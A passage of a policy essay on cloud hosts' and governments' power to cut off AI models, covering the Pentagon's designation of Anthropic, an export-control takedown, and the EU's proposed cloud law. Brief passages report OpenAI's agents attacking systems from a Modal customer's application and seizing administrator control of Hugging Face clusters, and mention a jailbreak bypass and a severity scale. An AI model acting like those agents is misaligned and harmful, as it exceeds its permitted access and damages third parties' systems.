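Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation against a critic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

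The appeals court applied a broader definition of supply-chain risk, which includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" how a product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought this could stop the military from doing work it considered necessary. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that contractors must obey the ban unless Anthropic wins its challenge.

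That reasoning may affect hosts as well as developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations. A cloud company that enforced a ban on mass surveillance against the Pentagon, as Microsoft did against an Israeli unit, might then risk designation.

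### Why some cut-offs were precise and others were not

| Cut-off | Who decided | Layer | Ground | Notice | Remedy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Rented servers | AWS's terms | About a day | Lawsuit; judge refused to restore service | About five weeks, until Parler found a new host |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Cloud storage and AI services | Ban on mass surveillance | Six-week review, announced publicly | None made public | No end date set |
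| Court prosecutor, 2025 | US government, through sanctions | Email, a finished application | Sanctions law | Not made public | Move to another provider | No end date set |
| Claude in Pentagon work, from March 2026 | Defense Department | Model, including through cloud resellers | Supply-chain risk | 180 days to remove it | Two lawsuits, one won and one lost | Still in force in November |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to everyone | Model, including through cloud resellers | Export control | Hours | Negotiation; a customer also sued | 18 days for Fable |

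In the precise cut-offs, the host or customer had already recorded the target as a separate account, service or contract. Microsoft could disable one unit's storage because the unit had its own subscriptions. In the Parler case, AWS wanted to stop certain posts but didn't run Parler's software. In the Fable case, Commerce wanted to keep a model from foreigners, but Anthropic had no record of its users' citizenship. Both companies ended up cutting off far more people than the intended targets.

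Anthropic could remove just two models and leave the rest running. A compute provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running, so it might have had to shut down a whole cluster to stop one model.

The return of Mythos shows that a more precise rule on access was possible for a small group. Commerce approved a list of organisations, and their foreign employees could use the model too, so Anthropic no longer had to ask about nationality. OpenAI likewise released GPT-5.6 at the government's request, first to a few partners whose names it had shared with officials. An approved list doesn't work for a general product like Fable, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports would have taken much longer than an evening and left the company with a vast store of identity documents to protect.

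Export law also limited what officials could do. According to Sacks, they wanted Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, but export law governs who may receive something. It gave Commerce no obvious way to order a better safety filter by a set date while leaving the model running. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process and technical standards.

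It has started developing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could help officials choose a proportionate response. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. But the companies writing the scale also sell the models, and no government has agreed to follow it.

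## What should limit the power of hosts over AI?

A host can close an account in minutes, often before anyone has established what the customer did. Much of the debate over how hosts should use this power began with websites. Some people want the law to require hosts to act against dangerous models. Others want hosts to stay neutral, as telephone companies do, and leave the judgement to courts and regulators. A third group would let hosts act only if they give reasons and allow an appeal.

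Suppose an electricity company tells a compute provider that someone is probing the electricity company's control systems from internet addresses assigned to one of the provider's customers. The customer rents 200 accelerators and runs a model on confidential computing hardware, so the provider can't read the prompts, the answers or the code. The provider can tell only that the machines are probably serving a model and that they have exchanged traffic with the electricity company for two days.

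The customer may be an attacker, a security firm that another department of the electricity company hired to test its defences, or a business whose systems an intruder has taken over. The last possibility is realistic, since OpenAI's agents launched attacks in July from an application belonging to an unsuspecting Modal customer.

### A legal duty to act

The best argument for giving providers a legal duty to act is that the people at risk have no contract with anyone involved. An electricity company under attack can't close the attacker's cloud account, and the provider may be the only party that can stop the attack in time. A provider that acts voluntarily also risks losing business to one that doesn't, whereas a legal duty binds both.

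California's vetoed SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, came close to this position. It would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down everything a customer was running, although it didn't say when they had to use that ability. Heim and colleagues also want hosts to enforce rules, but they would often leave the decision to a regulator.

If the provider had a duty to act on suspicion, it would probably disconnect the customer at once, which would stop the attack, whoever was behind it. But if the law punishes a missed attack and not a mistaken cut-off, the provider's safest course is to disconnect any customer who looks suspicious, even if it may be innocent. For similar reasons, banks under pressure to prevent money laundering have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones.

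A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a host has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom are helping with attacks. Its warning signs catch 95% of the attackers and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else:

attackers flagged: 10 × 0.95 ≈ 10

innocent customers flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About ten innocent customers would lose their service for every attacker. A victim's complaint is better evidence than a classifier's score, so the error rate in the electricity case should be lower. But the provider still couldn't rule out the security firm.

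A duty is easier to defend if it covers things a host can do reliably, such as keeping records, reporting specific threats and obeying a regulator's order. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind. A hosting company that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The act doesn't make the company search for such crimes, and it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

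### Neutrality

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, has made the best-known case for neutrality. In August 2022, Prince and a colleague compared Cloudflare's security services to a telephone line, which the phone company doesn't disconnect when a caller says something hateful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that autumn that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure should not police content.

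Their main reason is that these companies are unelected and usually have only blunt tools. They also fear that a company that uses its discretion once will face demands to use it again. Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and the forum 8chan in 2019. It reported that authoritarian governments then tried much more often to get it to drop human rights groups, often quoting its own justifications. This is the company's account, without figures, but hosts of AI models could expect the same. A host that blocks one model for political reasons will find it harder to refuse the next government that asks it to block another.

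Cloudflare departed from its neutral position three days after publishing it, when it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users were harassing and threatening people. Prince called the decision dangerous but said the threat to human life was growing faster than the police could respond.

Speed is also a problem in the electricity company's case. A neutral provider would pass on the complaint, keep its records and wait for a court order. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control of several Hugging Face clusters, and they did it over a weekend, when a judge might not see a request for an order until Monday.

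Neutral carriers can still block attacks. The EU's open internet rules forbid telecoms companies to favour some traffic over other traffic, but let them block traffic to protect network security. Neutrality is therefore most persuasive for lawful uses that a host merely dislikes, such as a model that imitates a politician's singing. It is also more plausible for a company that rents out bare machines than for a model API service, which already filters prompts and enforces a list of forbidden uses.

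### Action under rules of due process

Under the Santa Clara Principles, which a group of academics and civil society organisations first published in 2018, companies that remove content should publish figures on removals, notify the user and offer a meaningful appeal. The Principles were a response to social networks, but they could also apply to a host that suspends a customer.

In the electricity case, the provider could block traffic between the customer and the electricity company and leave everything else running. It needs only the network addresses to do this, so it can act even though the traffic is encrypted. It would then tell the customer what it had done and why. A security firm could show its contract, and a business that had been hacked would want to know. If the customer gave no believable answer, the provider could cut all the customer's outgoing traffic and go to the police.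 Employees who hadn't made the original decision would review it within a day.

This handles the case better than the alternatives because it stops the harm first and lets the customer correct a mistake. But notice warns a guilty customer, who may delete evidence or move to another host, so the provider should save its network records first. Police may also ask the provider not to tell the customer, much as many countries forbid banks to tell customers that they have reported them for suspected money laundering. A narrow block also works only while the targets are known. If the customer attacked hundreds of companies at once, the provider would have to cut off the customer's whole connection and review the decision afterwards.

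### When the host is also a competitor

An appeal to the host's own staff offers less protection if the host gains from the suspension. The three largest cloud providers sell their own models (Amazon's Nova, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's MAI) alongside models from laboratories they have invested in. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, part of it to be paid later, and Google owned about 14% of the company in early 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

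These stakes can distort a host's judgement in either direction. A host might hesitate to suspend a laboratory that it part-owns and that pays it for computing, but might be quicker to suspend a competitor. Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to act against it in June, when it warned officials about Anthropic's Fable. The published evidence doesn't show that either interest affected Amazon's actions, but a customer in Anthropic's position has no way to check whether one did.

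Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). The deals gave the cloud companies rights to revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. They also required the laboratories to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that this could make it harder for laboratories to change hosts and could give the hosts sensitive technical and business information that others lack. The report didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that the FTC, under the previous administration, had also begun to investigate Microsoft's licensing terms.

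In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but didn't control it, so there was no merger to investigate. Its separate inquiry into cloud services ended that July. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* summarises the findings: AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market, their power was entrenched, and customers very rarely switched providers. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them.

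The CMA's board chose a milder course in March 2026, accepting voluntary steps from AWS and Microsoft to make their clouds work together better and to cut egress fees, the charges for moving data out. Reactions in Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* were broadly positive, though some doubted how much "bite" the measures would have. The CMA was still talking to both companies in early December and had not ruled out a full investigation, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026).

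In October the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software instead. This could still affect cloud services, because the CMA found that Microsoft charges more for its software when customers run it on AWS or Google Cloud. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Proposed decision* (2026).

The European Commission has gone further, and in November 2025 began to investigate whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology platforms. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that they should, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission considered the companies' AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor"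 when customers choose a cloud. A final decision was still pending on 30 November, according to *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, a Reuters report published by CNA. If the Commission confirms its view, the companies will have six months to comply with rules that include limits on favouring their own products.

These inquiries are mostly about prices and lock-in. They could make a suspension less damaging by making it easier for customers to switch providers, but every proposal so far would still let the host decide whether to suspend a rival laboratory. Changing that would require a law that sends such cases to someone outside the company.

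### Foreign control and the EU's proposed cloud law

Customers in Europe also worry that a foreign government may control their cloud provider. Three non-European companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order that took Fable offline.

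The act would require public bodies to assess the risks of depending on a foreign cloud and then buy a service with a suitable "assurance level". The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The table summarises the levels, with the share of public-sector work that the Commission expects at each:

| Level | Main conditions | Expected share |
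|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU, and its machines and customers' data are there | 70% |
| 2 | Staff are in the EU too; no foreign state or company can read customers' data or disrupt the service | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the foreign country; staff are EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control, without exceptions; the provider effectively controls all the software | 1% |

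Digital-magazin's *Cloud* gives these numbers as shares of government data, while Mondaq gives them as shares of workloads, so they are best read as rough planning figures.

Level 2 addresses remote shut-off. A provider with a foreign parent must show that it has legal, technical and organisational measures to stop the parent or its government from disrupting the service. The parent also can't make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that neither EU nor national law recognises. This condition would have been relevant to the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. If the provider uses foreign software, it must block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the system, including during updates, and have a plan for moving to other software if a foreign country imposes restrictions.

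It is unclear whether an American company can meet these conditions. *Cloud* reports that a senior EU official said Amazon and Google would not have to change anything to reach level 2. According to Mondaq, a US provider may have to substantially separate its European operations from the parent company. This stricter reading fits the text better. A contract in Europe can't cancel a US order to the parent, so the provider would need systems that prevent the parent from carrying out the order. For example, European staff might hold all the passwords and encryption keys and refuse the parent's instructions.

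Level 3 is stricter, but its exception for recognised countries could matter a great deal. According to Mondaq, a country qualifies only if the EU considers its data protection adequate, it can't force providers to disrupt their services, and it keeps its market open to European clouds. The United States would struggle to meet the second condition. But *Cloud* reports that Dennis-Kenji Kipker, founder of the Cyberintelligence Institute in Frankfurt, sees the exception as a possible way in for US companies. American companies can also form joint ventures, such as S3NS, which the French company Thales runs in partnership with Google.

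Even level 4 has a gap, because the annexes expressly exclude hardware. *Cloud* describes the level as full European control from hardware to software, but a level 4 cloud could still run on American accelerators, and its owner might need an American licence to buy more.

#### The Parliament's draft report

The two members of the European Parliament responsible for the Cloud and AI Development Act presented their changes in November. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems "run on someone else's technology, and someone else can switch it off" (quoted in Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026).

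The Commission would let each country decide which work needs which level. The draft report would instead set a common list, to prevent countries from choosing whichever label suits them. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that critical health information, social security data and tax records would need level 3, while classified information and defence would need level 4. Private companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health would also have to assess their most critical activities. Organisations on a cloud that didn't meet the required level would have six months to move.

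Under this version, the hospital that uses Tarn, the discharge-letter model, could need a level 3 host if the hospital is public and the letters count as critical health information. Bedrock would then probably be unsuitable, even if it ran Tarn in a Stockholm data centre. The hospital would have six months to find another host, persuade Tarn's developer to offer the model there and test it on real letters.

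Neither version is law. A committee plans to vote in March 2027 and the whole Parliament in April. The Parliament and the member states then have to agree. A Jones Day analysis on Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption, while Techzine doesn't expect the act to become law before 2028.

#### Too weak or too strict?

European cloud companies say the proposal is too lenient. Their trade association, CISPE, objects in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) that almost any vendor can reach levels 1 and 2, so neither deserves to be called sovereign. It also warns that the criteria cover only subcontractors that have a direct contract with the provider, so a European reseller might be able to put its own name on a service that a foreign company further down the chain controls. Public bodies also wouldn't have to check whether a European service exists. Techzine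 notes that only 15 of 120 points in a tender would reward European value.

CISPE's members would gain from stricter rules, but the loophole is in the text. Cobbe and colleagues describe the same problem with their concept of the accountability horizon, since a rule that covers only the direct supplier misses whoever is behind that supplier. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objects instead to the Commission's recommendation of level 2 for courts, police and border guards, which she calls "institutionalised dependence".

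Critics on the other side expect the act to cost too much and protect too little. techUK, which represents British technology companies, estimates that losing access to contracts at levels 3 and 4 would cost the UK economy about £20 billion to £22 billion over five years. It also argues that the six-month deadline would create more demand than European hosts can meet. techUK has an interest too, but the Commission supports its second point by stating that Europe has too little data centre capacity. Raconteur reports that companies had booked all the rental capacity for Nvidia's two latest generations of chips until August or September 2026, and that prices had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour since the previous October.

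Raconteur also compares such rules to a tariff on American companies and doubts that European ownership gives the promised protection. In September 2024 a court in Ontario ordered the French provider OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data stored in France, the UK and Australia. The EU proposal would make European companies separate themselves from their foreign subsidiaries from level 2 upwards. That might have helped OVHcloud, but the court relied on its "virtual presence" in Canada, so a company that serves customers there might still have to obey such an order.

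The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, also criticized its economic case. The board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* shows that it gave the impact assessment a negative second opinion before letting the proposal proceed, and asked for migration costs to appear in the summary of costs and benefits. Those costs matter most to a hospital that already depends on an American cloud. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, but found the cost of moving existing systems harder to estimate.

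### Limits on a host that acts alone

The Digital Services Act already provides a legal model for notice, reasons and appeal. Any hosting company, including a cloud provider, must give a "statement of reasons" when it suspends a customer because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must set out the facts, the rule involved and how to contest the decision. The company must send it by the time the suspension starts, so the act does not require advance warning.

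The right to appeal is narrower. Only online platforms, which make users' material available to the public, must offer a free internal complaints system, supervised by staff and open for at least six months after a decision. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its ruling isn't binding. A model hub such as Hugging Face appears to be such a platform, but a company that rents out servers usually isn't. A developer who loses access to a whole cluster can therefore have fewer rights than someone whose model is removed from a hub. Extending the complaints system to compute providers would be a modest change with a clear benefit.

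A right to switch hosts helps a customer that has another host to move to. The EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since September 2025, lets a customer leave with no more than two months' notice. The old host must then normally help complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, hosts can't charge for switching. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to extend some of these standards to the UK.

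The right covers what belongs to the customer. Tarn's developer can take its weights, data and registry to another host. A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock can take its prompts and settings, but not Claude. The act is designed for customers that choose to leave, and it is less clear how much help a host owes a customer it has just suspended for suspected crime. A small developer benefits most from the right if it arranges a second host before there is a dispute.

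Independent review is the best answer to conflicts of interest. Courts provide it now, but Parler's failure to win an order against AWS shows how little they can do if the contract lets the host act immediately. A specialist panel that could rule within two or three days would be more useful. It could examine a host's confidential evidence without showing it to the customer, and it could stop a cloud company from suspending a rival on evidence that wouldn't justify suspending a partner. Someone would have to pay for the panel and give it the power to restore service, because otherwise a host could ignore its rulings.

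Public reporting could reveal whether a host treats its competitors more harshly than other customers, though it wouldn't restore anyone's account. The Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest hosts to publish figures on their moderation at least once a year. Totals alone won't show bias against one laboratory, because there are only a few laboratories. Reports would need to describe each large suspension individually, including the ground for it and how long it took to resolve.

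### When a government gives the order

Most of these limits assume that the host can reverse its decision. On 12 June, an appeal to Anthropic or AWS would have failed because neither could lawfully have restored foreign users' access. The Digital Services Act has separate notice rules for orders from authorities in EU countries, but its drafters didn't design it for orders from the US government. A public report would have appeared months later.

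A rule requiring notice and reasons might have changed the outcome if it had applied to the government instead of the host. Commerce gave Anthropic no details of the threat. With the evidence and a few days to respond, the company could have shown that other models found the same flaws, or offered the list of trusted partners that Commerce accepted two weeks later. Officials could object that a few days is too long if hostile hackers are already using the model. To address this, a law could allow an emergency order that expires after perhaps 72 hours unless the government justifies it to a judge.

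Independent review could also have changed the result, but only if the reviewer could suspend the order quickly. American law makes this difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from most of the rules courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies, so challengers have only narrower arguments, such as that an agency exceeded its powers. No court ruled on that argument before Commerce lifted the controls on Fable. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the first court decision came almost six months after the designation.

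The right to switch would have reduced the harm from losing Fable, though it would not have prevented the loss. Other Claude models and competitors' models remained available, and a hospital that had tested one in advance could have changed over within hours.

The proposed EU act would have helped less than its supporters suggested in June. It would require a level 2 host to be able to keep its own service running against a foreign government's wishes. But Commerce restricted an American developer's model, not AWS's data centres, and the developer then withdrew the model. Level 2's migration plan might have given customers a replacement, if auditors treated the model as a software component. To keep the same model running, a European host would have needed its own copy of the weights, which it had the legal right to use and the developer couldn't disable, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude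 on those terms.

An open-weight model on a European host comes closest to meeting them. No foreign government could switch it off remotely, though one could still restrict the supply of new chips. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, its developer couldn't withdraw it either, and a European regulator that wanted to stop it would have to find every host that held a copy.
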